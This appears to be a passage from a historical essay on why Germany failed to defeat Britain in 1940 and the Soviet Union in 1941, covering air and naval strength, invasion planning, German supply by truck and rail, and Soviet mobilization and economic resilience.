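German fighters shot down more British fighters than they lost, but not faster than Britain could replace them. Germany lost more aircraft overall. German records cited by NZETC, an online collection of New Zealand histories, show 1,733 German aircraft destroyed between 10 July and 31 October, compared with 915 from Fighter Command.

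In 1933 British air planners estimated that 50 fighter squadrons in heavy fighting would use up 1,000 aircraft a month, of which repair depots could return half and factories would have to build the rest. A civilian repair organization started work in January 1940 and repaired 4,955 aircraft of all types by the end of the year. Germany had considered a similar system in 1938, but Erhard Milch, deputy head of the Luftwaffe, argued that campaigns would be short and that damaged aircraft could wait for repair until after victory. In 1940 the Luftwaffe had to send badly damaged fighters back to workshops in Germany.

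Historians disagree about how close Fighter Command came to running out of aircraft. Christina Goulter, writing in RUSI's *The Battle of Britain*, finds that factory output did not cover weekly fighter losses until the week of 7 September. Dye finds that the number of fighters in service rose during the battle. The two accounts are compatible if Goulter counts only new aircraft, because squadrons also received large numbers of repaired ones.

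Pilots were harder to replace. According to Moore, the Hurricane and Spitfire squadrons had 893 operational pilots on 1 August and 828 on 31 August. Heavy fighting required about 470 trained replacements a month, but the final training units produced only about 260. The air force had already cut the time between a pilot's first lessons and his arrival at a fighter squadron from 28 weeks to 21, so many of the new pilots were not ready to fight. On 7 September Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, told a meeting that the command must prepare "to go downhill". He kept 29 squadrons up to strength, mostly in the south-east, and turned 19 others into training units. If he could hold out for a few more weeks, the weather would rule out an invasion until spring.

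Moore's figures are a good reason not to treat the British victory as assured. But the Luftwaffe was also losing pilots. Any who parachuted over England became prisoners, while most British pilots who baled out survived and could fly again. Dowding could have moved his squadrons north, beyond the range of German fighters, and brought them back if the invasion fleet sailed. The Luftwaffe would have had to do much better than it did to win control of the air by mid-September.

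### The invasion fleet and the Royal Navy

The German plan, codenamed Sea Lion, called for a first wave of nine divisions to land between Folkestone and Brighton, with airborne troops in support. About 138,000 men would land in the first two days, and 248,000 within two weeks. Germany had almost no landing craft, so the navy collected river barges from across western Europe. Only about a third had engines, and tugs would have to tow even those across the Channel.

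Most of the figures below come from the British official history, Collier's *The Defense of the United Kingdom* (1957). Its chapter *The Invasion Risk* has the figures for German shipping requisitioned by 4 September, and *After Dunkirk* has those for the larger British warships in home waters at the beginning of July. The figures for German destroyers and British patrol craft come from the naval historian Andrew Gordon in *The Battle of Britain*.

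| German invasion fleet and escort | Royal Navy in home waters |
|---|---|
| 168 transports | 5 battleships and battlecruisers |
| 1,910 barges | 1 aircraft carrier |
| 419 tugs and trawlers | 11 cruisers |
| 1,600 motor-boats | 80 destroyers |
| 10 destroyers | about 700 armed patrol craft |

Germany had lost ten destroyers, half its force, in Norway that spring. By September, Gordon writes, Britain had 67 destroyers and six cruisers ready to respond immediately to an invasion alarm, and about 200 patrol craft watching off the French coast each night. The invasion fleet could not use the narrowest part of the Channel because its ports and landing beaches were not opposite each other. The shortest routes were 50 to 70 miles (80 to 110 km) and would have taken the barges about 12 hours, much of it in darkness, when the Luftwaffe could do little to protect them.

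According to *The Invasion Risk*, the German navy also wanted ten days' notice to sweep British mines and lay its own, so a landing on 21 September required an order on the 11th. Hitler put off the decision until the 14th and then until the 17th. By then the next possible date was 27 September, the last day with a suitable moon and tide until 8 October. On the 17th he postponed the landing and told the navy to disperse some of the ships, because British bombers were attacking them in port. By 21 September, British bombers and other forces had sunk or damaged more than a tenth of the transports and barges. On 12 October Hitler gave up on landing in 1940.

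Meanwhile, land defences were improving. The army's stock of two-pounder anti-tank guns rose from 176 in June to 498 at the end of August. Even then, only four of its divisions were fully equipped.

### The Sandhurst war game

In 1974 the *Daily Telegraph* and Paddy Griffith, a historian at Sandhurst, the British army's officer academy, organized a war game to explore what would have happened if Hitler had launched Sea Lion. About 30 people took part. British and German teams made land, sea, air and political decisions, and umpires judged the results. The senior umpires included Adolf Galland, a German fighter pilot in the Battle of Britain, and Friedrich Ruge, the admiral who had planned Sea Lion's minefields.

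Before the game started, a computer simulated further air fighting and produced exaggerated claims of British losses. These claims gave the German players a reason to invade even though the Luftwaffe had not won. The organizers also assumed that the Royal Navy's main forces would arrive too late to stop the first crossing.

In a wargame of a German invasion of Britain, rough seas delayed the landing until 22 September. About 80,000 infantry and 8,000 airborne troops then landed, advanced roughly a dozen miles and captured two ports, but the British had wrecked the docks at Folkestone. Two days later, 17 British cruisers and 57 destroyers intercepted the follow-up force and sank 65 per cent of its barges, losing two destroyers. The troops ashore ran short of ammunition and surrendered on 28 September. Of some 90,000 who had landed, 15,400 got back to France. Gordon, Goulter and Sheffield report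 in *The Battle of Britain Debate* that the umpires unanimously judged the invasion a failure.

The game had flaws. The map covered only the coast from Portsmouth to Ipswich, which helped the British players guess where the landing would come, and they moved four extra divisions south during the delay. The organizers also knew less about the German fleet than historians do now. In the actual plan, the follow-up forces were to cross with the first troops, so the British could not have intercepted them separately two days later. However, the game favored the Germans by letting their first crossing through almost untouched. The game is decent evidence that an invasion without air superiority would have failed, but it didn't test what would have happened if the Luftwaffe had first defeated Fighter Command.

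### Whether the air force or the navy was decisive

In 2006 a magazine article based partly on interviews with Gordon, Goulter and Gary Sheffield caused a public row by suggesting that the navy, not the air force, had prevented an invasion. Gordon and colleagues replied that none of them had credited the navy with winning the air battle and that both services were vital, though they still weigh the two differently.

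Goulter's RUSI paper cites German documents showing that Hitler and his staff made air superiority the chief condition for a landing. The Luftwaffe failed to achieve it, and Hitler postponed the operation two days after heavy air losses on 15 September. Collier also concludes that the outcome was decided in the air, and thinks Hitler would probably have risked a landing if the Luftwaffe had won.

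Gordon answers that the German navy had wanted to avoid the operation from the start, and that the air defeat gave it an excuse. The German naval staff reported in 1944 that even air superiority could not have guaranteed the transports' safety from the British fleet. The Luftwaffe had a poor record against warships in open water. In days of attacks off Norway it sank only two of the Home Fleet's destroyers, and the four it sank at Dunkirk could not manoeuvre freely at speed. It became much better at attacking ships in 1941, but Gordon argues that it lacked that skill in 1940.

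Gordon's evidence is strong, but the Luftwaffe could already restrict the navy in narrow waters. *After Dunkirk* records that the destroyers based at Dover withdrew to Portsmouth and that German guns and aircraft made daylight patrols in the strait seem inadvisable. In May the British chiefs of staff had advised that if Germany won complete control of the air, the navy could hold up an invasion for a time but not indefinitely. Sheffield, writing on land warfare for RUSI's *The Battle of Britain*, finds it persuasive that the navy could have destroyed the barges even after a British defeat in the air, but only at a cost.

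The disagreement is partly about two different questions. The air battle best explains why Hitler did not try to invade in September. The navy is the main reason an invasion would probably have failed, and it explains why Germany needed such a complete victory in the air. Poland had no comparable second defence behind its army.

### Imports, cities and production

German bombers could still cross the Channel. From 7 September 1940 to mid-May 1941 the Luftwaffe attacked British cities, mostly at night, when fighters could rarely find its aircraft. The raids killed more than 40,000 civilians, but Collier judges that they never came close to breaking the national will to fight.

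As an island, Britain also depended on ships for much of its food and raw materials. German submarines could now use French Atlantic ports, and enemy action sank about 4 million tons of Allied and neutral merchant shipping in 1940. Collier considers the defence of this trade as important as any part of home defence. Britain was also running out of gold and dollars, because its engineering firms had switched from exports to weapons. Gordon thinks Britain would soon have had to "make peace or starve" if the American Congress had not agreed in early 1941 to supply it without immediate payment. He also thinks the air victory helped persuade Americans that Britain was worth supporting.

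British industry was still far from fully mobilized in 1940. Fighter production was furthest ahead because the government had begun expanding it years before the war. Army equipment came more slowly. According to *After Dunkirk*, the army had left about 600 tanks and more than 1,000 field and heavier guns in France. Factories delivered an average of 123 infantry and cruiser tanks a month from June to August. Field gun deliveries rose from 42 in June to 72 in August, about enough for one of the home army's 27 divisions. At that rate, equipping all of them from new production would have taken more than two years. Hitler stopped most of the invasion preparations in January 1941, when most of Britain's industrial mobilization was still to come. British munitions output roughly tripled between 1940 and 1943.

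## Distance and supply: why the German invasion of the Soviet Union ran down in 1941

The Soviet Union had far more land than Poland or France, though no sea to keep the German army out. On 22 June 1941 about 3 million German soldiers and half a million troops from Germany's allies invaded it with 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses. Their objectives were 1,000 to 1,500 km away. By early December the invaders had come close to Moscow, where they stopped and then had to retreat. Historians still disagree about whether distance and supply made this failure nearly unavoidable, or whether Hitler's decisions and the weather caused it.

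### Why an attack weakens as it advances

Clausewitz's *On War* lists seven reasons why an attack loses force. They include longer supply lines, the need to occupy and guard captured territory, battle losses and sickness, sieges, slackening effort and the desertion of allies. A few attacks bring peace before any of this matters. But an attacker that continues past its culminating point, the point at which it has just enough strength left to defend itself, risks a counterattack that is usually much more violent than the original attack.

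Clausewitz thought commanders would find the culminating point of an attack hard to recognize, because it depends on the strength of both sides. An attack can keep succeeding while it weakens, if the defender weakens faster.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a simple model of how distance weakens a state, the "loss of strength gradient". *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering 2012) explains that in this model a state is strongest at home and grows weaker with distance because of the cost of transport, or in Boulding's words, "the further, the weaker". An invader loses its superiority at the point where its strength falls below the defender's. The gradient is hard to measure, and by 1989 Boulding thought it "virtually impossible" to construct a variable for power. In 1941 the German army's strength did not fall smoothly with distance from Germany, because it depended on the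 distance to the nearest working railhead, which engineers could move forward.

### A plan to win near the border

German planners expected to destroy the Red Army west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers, which cross the route to Moscow roughly 500 km from the 1941 border. According to Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, German intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had too few reserves to replace the armies it would lose there, so the rest of the campaign would mostly involve occupying territory. The generals thought it would take 11 to 14 weeks, including a three-week pause to resupply.

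German planners warned in a memorandum, now in the collection of Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project, that Germany must keep the Russians from taking up new positions in the rear and prevent their army from regenerating. Hitler made the same point at a conference on 31 July 1940, according to *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955), a US Department of the Army study based on captured records and the accounts of German generals. He allowed five months for the campaign and said it made sense only if Germany smashed the Soviet Union "in one fell swoop", because gaining territory would not be enough.

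The supply plan followed from this. Davie (2017), in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War*, describes how it was supposed to work:

1. Trucks would carry supplies from depots on the border to the armies fighting the first big battles.
2. Engineers would restore one double-track railway for each of the three army groups.
3. The railways would fill a new supply base about 400 km inside Soviet territory. For Army Group Centre, which was heading for Moscow, this base would be at Minsk.
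4. Trucks from Minsk would supply a second big battle around Smolensk.

The German plan provided for two decisive battles. If the Soviet Union still had a strong army after the second, the Germans would have to fight at the end of a supply line they had not yet built.

### How far trucks could carry supplies

The long-distance truck fleet could carry 60,000 tonnes at once, and the invading army needed about 32,000 tonnes a day. From these figures Davie calculates that the trucks could support it up to about 300 km from the depots. This implies that each truck could take its load 150 km forward and drive back again in a day. The amount it delivered then depended on the length of the round trip:

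tonnes delivered per day = tonnes carried × km driven per day ÷ (2 × distance to the front)

Suppose a column carries 60 tonnes and drives 300 km a day. The table shows how many tonnes a day it would deliver, alongside the figures for the whole fleet.

| Distance to the front | Round trip | One column | Whole fleet | Fleet with 30% of its trucks missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 1 day | 60 | 60,000 | 42,000 |
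| 300 km | 2 days | 30 | 30,000 | 21,000 |
| 450 km | 3 days | 20 | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| 600 km | 4 days | 15 | 15,000 | 10,500 |

Doubling the distance halves the amount delivered. At 300 km the full fleet almost meets the army's needs, and at 600 km it meets less than half of them. If 30 per cent of the trucks are missing, the fleet can meet the full need only up to about 200 km. These figures overstate what the trucks could deliver, because they leave out loading time and the fuel the trucks burned, and they assume 300 km of driving a day, which few Soviet roads would have allowed.

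Germany had too few trucks from the start. Martin van Creveld (2023), in *Russian roulette*, a chapter of a book first published in 1977, writes that Hitler loved cars and spectacular military vehicles but had no patience for the long-term work of building a balanced motorized army. To enlarge the fleet for the invasion, the army took trucks from civilian firms and occupied countries. Weapons and Warfare cites van Creveld's count of 2,000 different types, which must have made it very hard to supply spare parts.

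The number of working transport vehicles fell by 25 to 30 per cent in the first month, according to Megargee. By 18 November, 30 per cent of the army's 500,000 cars and trucks were gone and another 55 per cent needed repair, leaving only about 75,000 in good order. These later figures come from the diary of Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, as cited in the CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point*.

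### The railways

Beyond the range of its trucks, the army depended on trains. Soviet tracks were about 9 cm wider than German ones, so German trains could not use them until engineers had moved the rails. Van Creveld blamed the supply crisis mainly on this difference in gauge, but Davie (2024) disagrees in *A Response to 'Russia's Iron Horse and its Logistic Limitation'*. Engineers had already converted about 16,000 km of track by 8 August, and German trains were unloading at Smolensk by the end of the month.

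But the converted lines could carry only a few trains. A steam locomotive normally worked between its own depot and the next, about 80 km down the line, so traffic depended on how many engines each depot could keep running. Retreating Soviet railway workers had taken most of their locomotives with them and wrecked the depots, water supplies and bridges. German engineers tried to stay within seven days of the advancing troops, so they relaid track and left the signals, telephones and depots for later. The army also ran its railways badly. The transport officer of Army Group Centre didn't realize until August that he couldn't reach his target of 24 trains a day without having them unloaded on arrival.

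The plan required 24 trains a day for each army group, or 72 in all. According to Halder's diary, 30 to 40 trains arrived each day towards the end of July, and 59 a day by 11 September. In the first half of August the armies used 340 trainloads of ammunition, almost 23 a day. At late July's rate of delivery, that would have left little room for fuel and food.

The planned number of trains was also too low, because it allowed for ammunition, fuel and some food but not for replacement soldiers, horses or equipment. Davie notes that later in the war a single army group needed 75 trains a day for normal operations and more than 100 in heavy fighting.

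An average of 47.5 trains a day crossed into the occupied Soviet territories in the last four weeks of 1941. In 1942, after Germany had put much more labour and material into the lines, the average was 108. The distance from Germany was at least as great in 1942, so it did not set a fixed limit on supply. Greater distance meant that the Germans had to rebuild more railway, and the army could not wait for that work without giving the Soviet Union time to recover.

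Outsiders had trouble seeing how weak the supply system was. In the winter of 1941–42, American intelligence analysts estimated that the railways could bring 275 supply trains a day to the main German bases, four or five times the true figure.

### The halts at Smolensk and before Moscow

The first two weeks went almost as planned. According to a US Army history on ibiblio, Army Group Centre had advanced up to 285 miles (460 km) by early July. On 3 July Halder wrote that it was probably no exaggeration to say Germany had won the campaign within 14 days. The army group reached Smolensk in mid-July, nearly 400 km short of Moscow.

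It stopped there for more than a month, and Davie finds that even after this pause it did not have enough supplies to reach Moscow. Its commander, Fedor von Bock, needed 30 trains a day to build up stocks and got 18 at best, according to Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR's railway system*. In late August Hitler sent part of Bock's force south, where it helped surround Kiev and capture more than 600,000 Soviet soldiers.

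The offensive against Moscow began around the start of October, when Bock was receiving about 29 trains a day. At first the Germans advanced up to 200 km, took more than 685,000 prisoners and opened a gap 480 km wide in the Soviet line. But in mid-October rain turned the roads to mud, and supplies could not get through. While the Germans waited for the ground to freeze, the Soviet command put militia and security troops into defences that 440,000 civilians had helped to dig.

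By early November the average German infantry division was at 65 per cent of its strength and the average armoured division at 35 per cent. Megargee thinks this would have been a sensible time to go over to the defensive, if it wasn't already too late. Halder and the other senior commanders believed that the Red Army was even closer to collapse, so they attacked again in mid-November. The advance ended on 5 December, just as a Soviet counteroffensive began. The commanders had badly misjudged their enemy. According to ibiblio, by 7 December German radio monitors had detected two dozen more Soviet brigades and divisions facing Bock than on 15 November.

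The Germans had gone past their culminating point, with much the result Clausewitz had described. In the winter that followed, the Second Panzer Army could move no more than 360 tons of supplies a day, compared with the 2,500 to 3,000 tons an army's transport normally moved.

### Supply, Kiev or the weather

Van Creveld thought the supply system could not have carried the army to Moscow on the planned timetable. According to Weapons and Warfare, he estimated that reaching the city by road would have taken at least ten times as many trucks as Germany had. The formula above gives a lower figure of three to four times the original fleet to deliver 32,000 tonnes a day over 1,000 km, or about five times if 30 per cent of the trucks were missing. Van Creveld must have assumed slower or less reliable trucks to reach his higher figure, but by either estimate the army could not have reached Moscow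 at full strength without railways.

The historian David Stahel puts more weight on exhaustion. He argues that by August, before the turn to Kiev and well before the autumn mud, the armoured divisions had lost so many tanks, trucks and men that Germany had missed its chance of a quick victory.

The main alternative explanation is that Hitler lost the campaign by sending forces to Kiev instead of straight to Moscow. Halder had wanted to attack Moscow directly because he believed the Soviets would commit everything to defending their capital and lose it all. His evidence needs some caution and is probably less reliable than the train numbers. He had favoured an attack towards Moscow since July 1940, he was one of the generals whose accounts the Department of the Army used, and Megargee warns that he edited his diary heavily after the war.

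A better version of the argument doesn't rely on Halder. A historian quoted in the online discussion *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)* points out that on 15 July the army's chief supply officer thought Bock could attack Moscow with 17 divisions while the rest of his forces stayed near Smolensk. Bock had about 30,000 tons of working truck capacity, and the railways had promised 6,300 tons a day to the base around Minsk, about 700 km from Moscow. If the trucks drove 300 km a day, they could have made the 1,400 km round trip often enough to deliver some 6,400 tons a day, about as much as the railways had promised. At the average rate for the whole invasion, 17 divisions would have needed about 4,000 tons a day, though seven of them were armoured or motorized and would have used more.

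So supply did not rule out a smaller attack on Moscow in the summer, at least in theory. But Bock would have sent 17 divisions deep into enemy territory with the Soviet armies around Kiev still on their southern flank. The divisions might have reached the city, but it seems unlikely that they could have surrounded and held it. The turn south probably used up several weeks of good weather, but Bock would have spent part of that time waiting for trains anyway.

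Bad weather could stop the German army only because the army was already late. Its timetable had the campaign finishing by the end of September at the latest. Mud halted a successful offensive in October, and the cold did enormous damage afterwards. Weather is the most popular explanation for the German failure, and the CIA article opens with "General Winter" stopping the Germans just short of their objectives.

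Poor supply also made the cold more harmful. Much of the army's winter clothing sat in depots at the railheads, and ibiblio reports that the troops had received less than a third of it because there was no transport to bring it forward. Many German locomotives had no covered depots, and by February 1942 at least 70 per cent of them were out of service.

Supply and wear are the best explanation for the long halt at Smolensk and for the weakness of the divisions that attacked Moscow in November. They don't prove that a German victory was impossible. The army had enough supplies in early October to break through the Soviet front, and a Soviet government with less will or fewer reserves might have collapsed.

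### What distance could not do alone

Distance protected the Soviet Union most directly in the first weeks. An advance of 460 km, enough to take an army from the German border past Paris, left the Germans still about 600 km from Moscow. Their supply trucks had to make a longer round trip every day.

But distance had not protected Russia in February 1918, when its army was falling apart after the revolution. German troops, partly travelling by train, advanced about 240 km within a week against almost no resistance, and Russia signed a harsh peace treaty in March. The campaign fits well with Clausewitz's view, quoted at the start of the Department of the Army's study, that Russia could be subdued only by its own weakness and internal dissension.

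In 1941, much of the strain on German supply came from Soviet resistance. The army needed 23 trainloads of ammunition a day in August because it was fighting hard battles. If the Red Army had stopped fighting in July, the 30 to 40 trains then arriving each day might well have been enough for an army of occupation. Soviet demolition also slowed the repair of each kilometre of railway.

German losses show most clearly why it mattered that the Soviet Union kept fighting. Mark Harrison's *Barbarossa* (1992) puts German casualties in the east at about 750,000 by December 1941, including nearly 200,000 dead. Germany had suffered some 156,000 casualties in the whole western campaign of 1940, including 30,000 dead. The eastern figure is almost five times as high, but the eastern campaign had lasted nearly four times as long, so weekly losses were similar, at about 30,000 men in the east and 25,000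 in the west. By 3 August, after six weeks in the east, Germany had lost 179,500 men, not many more than in the six weeks it took to defeat France. The French government signed an armistice after those six weeks, but the Soviet government fought on, and German losses kept rising at about the same rate.

The Soviet decision to keep fighting was not quite as firm as it later looked. Harrison describes Stalin withdrawing to a country house near Moscow in late June, depressed by the defeats. In early October, according to Marshal Georgy Zhukov, Stalin tried to make peace with Hitler by offering him the Baltic region, Belorussia, Moldavia and part of Ukraine. A settlement on those terms would have given Germany a great victory when its army was close to exhaustion. Distance had given the Soviet government several months to recover from its first defeats, but it could keep fighting only because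 it was also raising new armies to replace the ones it had lost.

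## How the Soviet Union replaced the armies it lost in 1941

When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Red Army had about 5.5 million men. David Glantz's *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945* (2001) estimates that it lost at least 2.8 million by 1 October and another 1.6 million by the end of the year. These totals seem to include the wounded, because the official figures he reprints for 1941 show 4.3 million casualties, of whom nearly 3 million were dead, missing or captured. The Soviet Union stayed in the war because it kept forming new divisions. Most of them were smaller and worse equipped than the ones they replaced, and supplying them nearly exhausted the economy.

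### What German intelligence missed

Megargee reports that German planners thought the Red Army had 2 million men in all, less than half the true number, but overestimated the number of units near the western border by 30 to 50 per cent. These errors help explain why the planners expected to destroy the Red Army there.

*Soviet Forces*, a web page of unit counts for the 1941 campaign, lists 304 Soviet divisions on 22 June. Only 171 were in the western military districts, while 57 were in a reserve under the high command and 76 were in the interior or the Far East. The reserve included the 16th Army, which came from east of Lake Baikal, the 19th from the North Caucasus and the 20th from the Orel region, south of Moscow. These three armies fought the Germans at Smolensk in July, after Halder had decided the campaign was practically won.

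On 11 August Halder admitted in his diary that the Germans had underestimated the "Russian colossus". They had expected about 200 divisions and had now counted 360. The new ones were often poorly armed and led, he wrote, but "if we smash a dozen of them, the Russians simply put up another dozen". Even 360 was probably too low, since Glantz's figures, cited by Megargee, put Soviet strength at 401 divisions on 1 August.

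Megargee blames the error partly on the generals' racist belief that the Soviet state would collapse after one hard blow. Soviet secrecy also made intelligence difficult to gather, and counting existing divisions could not show how many more the country could form from reservists.

### Calling up the reservists

Glantz and the historian Jonathan House estimate that about 14 million Soviet men had at least basic military training by 1941. On the first day of the war, the government ordered most military districts to call up men born between 1905 and 1918. These districts were regional commands that kept lists of reservists and ran the depots. By 1 July the government had called up 5.3 million men. *Volume IIIB*, part of a statistical study of the campaign, puts the total for 1941 at about 11.8 million conscripts and reservists.

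The districts built each new division around a cadre of officers and experienced soldiers from existing units, and filled the other places with reservists. The high command then grouped the new divisions into armies. It sent some straight to the front and kept others in reserve, with between two and ten reserve armies under its direct control at various times in the first seventeen months of the war.

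Poland had also relied on reservists, but German troops reached many of its units before they finished assembling. Most Soviet divisions formed hundreds of kilometres behind the front, where only bombers could have reached them.

The table shows the results, using Glantz's figures. The December row counts two brigades as one division.

| | Formed since 22 June | Lost since 22 June | In existence |
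|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 1941 | 0 | 0 | 303 |
| 1 August 1941 | 144 | 46 | 401 |
| 31 December 1941 | about 518 | 229 | about 592 |

Glantz writes that the Red Army "raised" the equivalent of 821 divisions in this period, but his total appears to include the 303 it already had. For example, the total includes 31 mechanized divisions, the same number as before the war, while *Soviet Forces* lists only three new ones at the front. Subtracting the original 303 leaves 518.

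The Red Army formed new divisions faster than it lost old ones. In the first 40 days, it lost 11 or 12 divisions and formed 36 every ten days. Over the next five months, it lost about 12 and formed about 25 every ten days. The lag relevant to the timing condition in the first section was only a few weeks.

*Soviet Forces* counts 294 new divisions and 182 new brigades assigned to active fronts by the end of 1941. That is the equivalent of about 20 divisions every ten days, still well above the rate of loss. It separately lists another 139 divisions that either had not gone to an active front or were existing units with new names.

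*Evolution Under Fire* (Popowych, 2015), a Canadian staff college paper, gives a much lower figure of 194 new divisions and 94 brigades in 1941. If that figure is right, new units barely covered the losses, and the Red Army depended more on prewar divisions brought from the interior. The figure may leave out militia and cavalry, since *Soviet Forces* counts 182 new regular rifle divisions at the front. The exact surplus is uncertain, but all these counts imply that the Soviet Union formed at least as many divisions as it lost.

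### Smaller and simpler units

The new divisions were weaker than the old ones. Stalin's purge of 1937–38 had removed much of the experienced officer corps, and the army had then expanded so quickly that many of the replacement officers had little training. Glantz (1987), in *The Great Patriotic War and the Maturation of Soviet Operational Art*, argues that these officers could not control the army's large and complicated units and that industry could not equip those units. By late summer the high command had dismantled most of the large units that the Germans had not already destroyed.

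The Red Army abolished the rifle corps, the level of command between an army and its divisions, so each army commander controlled five or six divisions or brigades directly. The planned strength of a rifle division fell from about 14,500 men in April 1941 to 11,626 in December. The Red Army also formed rifle brigades of about 4,400 men, which were easier to command. It moved much of the divisions' artillery to the high command, which could send it where it was most needed.

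The cuts went furthest in the tank forces. The army replaced its mechanized corps and tank divisions with brigades planned to have 46 tanks each, 20 of them light. Cavalry had to do some of the work of the missing armour. A count of divisions therefore overstates how much fighting power the Soviet Union had replaced, though the simpler units were better suited to the officers and weapons it still had.

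The high command also wasted many of its new units. Popowych describes reserves going into battle piecemeal to plug holes in the front. Glantz's 2001 survey lists a series of Soviet counterattacks from June to September that older histories mostly ignored. He judges most of them futile, because the high command overrated its own troops and underrated the Germans. The largest, near Smolensk in late August and September, badly weakened the armies on the road to Moscow and contributed to their collapse in October. But he thinks the August fighting around Smolensk helped persuade Hitler to turn towards Kiev. In December the high command used its reserves better, assembling several armies near Moscow before it counterattacked.

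### Weapons for the new armies

Soviet factories were making weapons on a large scale before the invasion. Mark Harrison explains that the Soviet Union rearmed through most of the 1930s as insurance against war in general, without preparing for a particular date. This was expensive and left the army permanently halfway through re-equipping, but it meant that the production lines were running when the war began. The table shows average monthly output.

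| | 1940 | January–June 1941 | July–December 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 230 | 300 | 800 |
| Aircraft | 700 | 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Guns and mortars | 4,000 | nearly 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Rifles | over 100,000 | 175,000 | 270,000 |

Harrison gives inconsistent figures for Soviet aircraft production in the second half of 1941. He puts it at 3,300 a month, but his quarterly figures, just over 2,200 a month for July to September and just over 1,000 for October to December, average about 1,600. The lower number must be right, because at 3,300 a month factories would have made 19,800 aircraft in six months, more than the roughly 15,700 made in all of 1941.

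Even the higher rates of production were small compared with the army's losses. In the worst weeks of the winter, front-line forces lost a sixth of their aircraft, a seventh of their guns and mortars and a tenth of their armoured vehicles every week. On average, a Soviet combat aircraft lasted three months and a gun 18 weeks.

The army had started with more than 23,000 tanks and 20,000 combat aircraft, according to *Soviet Forces*. Many were obsolete, but they allowed the Soviet Union to absorb losses while production increased. At 800 tanks a month, factories would have needed more than two years to replace the original tank force, so the army that defended Moscow consisted mostly of infantry.

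Production then fell as the battle for Moscow began. The Soviet Union was moving its main arms plants from the war zone to the Urals and western Siberia in a crash programme that nobody had planned before the war. The plants produced nothing while their machinery was on trains, and aircraft output fell by more than half between the third and fourth quarters. Monthly output of the T-34 and KV, the best Soviet tanks, fell from 540 to 400. In December the aircraft industry delivered 39 per cent of the planned aircraft and 24 per cent of the engines, and in early January shell output was 20 to 30 per cent of the plan.

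The civilian economy was in even worse condition. Between the first and second halves of 1941, supplies of coal and electricity fell by a third and steel by as much as half, and the grain harvest was two-fifths smaller than in 1940. Arms factories could not run for long without steel, power, or food for their workers. Harrison considers the winter of 1941–42 the worst moment of the war for Soviet supply because the gap between what the army needed and what it received was widest then.

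### The human cost

About 1.75 million Soviet soldiers died in the first six months, roughly nine for every German soldier killed on that front. Harrison's death toll apparently excludes prisoners still alive at the end of the year, most of whom later died in German captivity.

Some of these deaths resulted directly from how the Soviet Union raised and used new troops. The authorities sent militia units of factory workers into battle with almost no training and too few weapons or officers. Commanders generally planned operations without estimating casualties, and Harrison thinks this habit, formed in the emergency of 1941, continued long after the emergency had passed. The defenders of 1941 had few good options, but the failed counterattacks suggest that the army could have gained the same time with fewer deaths.

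Civilians suffered as badly as soldiers. In besieged Leningrad, more people starved to death each month that winter than German bombs killed in Britain during the whole war. Stalin had been reluctant to evacuate the city's civilians because he did not want to signal a retreat.

### The October crisis

In October it was unclear whether the state would last long enough to use its new armies. Harrison follows an account in which Stalin offered Hitler peace on 7 October, just after the Germans broke through west of Moscow. Stalin's biographer Dmitrii Volkogonov dated the offer to July, which Harrison thinks is a mistake. The story depends heavily on Zhukov's memory, so it is weaker evidence than the production figures, but it suggests that Stalin himself doubted the outcome.

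About a week later, many people in Moscow reached the same conclusion. German troops were approaching, the main government offices were leaving the city, and a false rumour spread that Stalin had left too. Crowds rioted and looted public property. Harrison points out that Muscovites rioted because they thought their leaders had abandoned them, not because they were hungry. People in Leningrad had far less to eat that winter, but order there did not break down to the same extent.

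### Why the economy did not collapse in 1942

The Soviet Union got through the winter, but in 1942 its economy was weaker still. Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, asks why the economy didn't collapse that year, as Russia's had in the First World War. Soviet GDP was about a third lower than in 1940 and well below Germany's. He suspects that the country could not produce enough to both replace the army's losses and maintain its civilian population and equipment. It put the army first, so its forces grew while its population shrank and its machinery wore out.

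Harrison explains the danger with a model in which each citizen chooses between working for the war effort and looking after himself. He calls the two types mice and rats, though he doesn't mean it as a moral judgement. Mice obey orders and live on their rations. Rats steal food, desert, or seize property that they hope to keep if the enemy wins. People choose whichever they expect to leave them better off:

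1. Loyalty pays less as more people become rats, because production falls and defeat becomes more likely.
2. Stealing pays well when few people do it, since there is plenty to take. It pays less as rats multiply, because they have to share what is left and are more likely to face punishment.
3. Once defeat looks close, stealing pays more again. The state can no longer punish anyone, and the new rulers may let thieves keep what they took.

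The following numbers are invented, but they show how this can lead to a sudden collapse.

| Share of rats | Payoff to stealing | Payoff to loyalty before invasion | Payoff to loyalty after heavy losses | Payoff to loyalty after further losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 30% | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

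In Harrison's model, the share of rats, people who steal instead of working, settles at 10 per cent before the invasion. If it rises to 40 per cent, people still gain more from loyalty and go back to work. Above 70 per cent, the threshold Harrison calls the point of collapse, they gain more from stealing, so those still loyal have a reason to switch and the war effort collapses. Heavy losses of territory reduce the gain from loyalty, which lowers the threshold to 50 per cent and raises the normal share of rats above 20 per cent. After further losses, people gain more from stealing whatever the share of rats, and collapse is certain.

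Harrison finds plenty of evidence that Soviet citizens made such calculations. Collective farmers secretly agreed how to divide the fields before the Germans arrived. Thieves looted some of the trains carrying factory equipment east. Millions of encircled soldiers surrendered despite orders to fight on, and food administrators sold rations on the black market.

Because people acted on what they expected, the government tried to hide how badly the war was going. It suppressed news of defeats and executed people for spreading rumours, some of which were true. In the autumn of 1941 it closed Moscow and Leningrad to refugees from the occupied areas, who would have described what they had seen.

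The Soviet government also made disloyalty more dangerous. Order 270, issued in August 1941, punished the families of soldiers who let themselves be captured. Order 227 of July 1942 put troops behind the lines to shoot men who retreated without permission. Courts sent hundreds of thousands of workers to prisons and labour camps for leaving their jobs in war industry.

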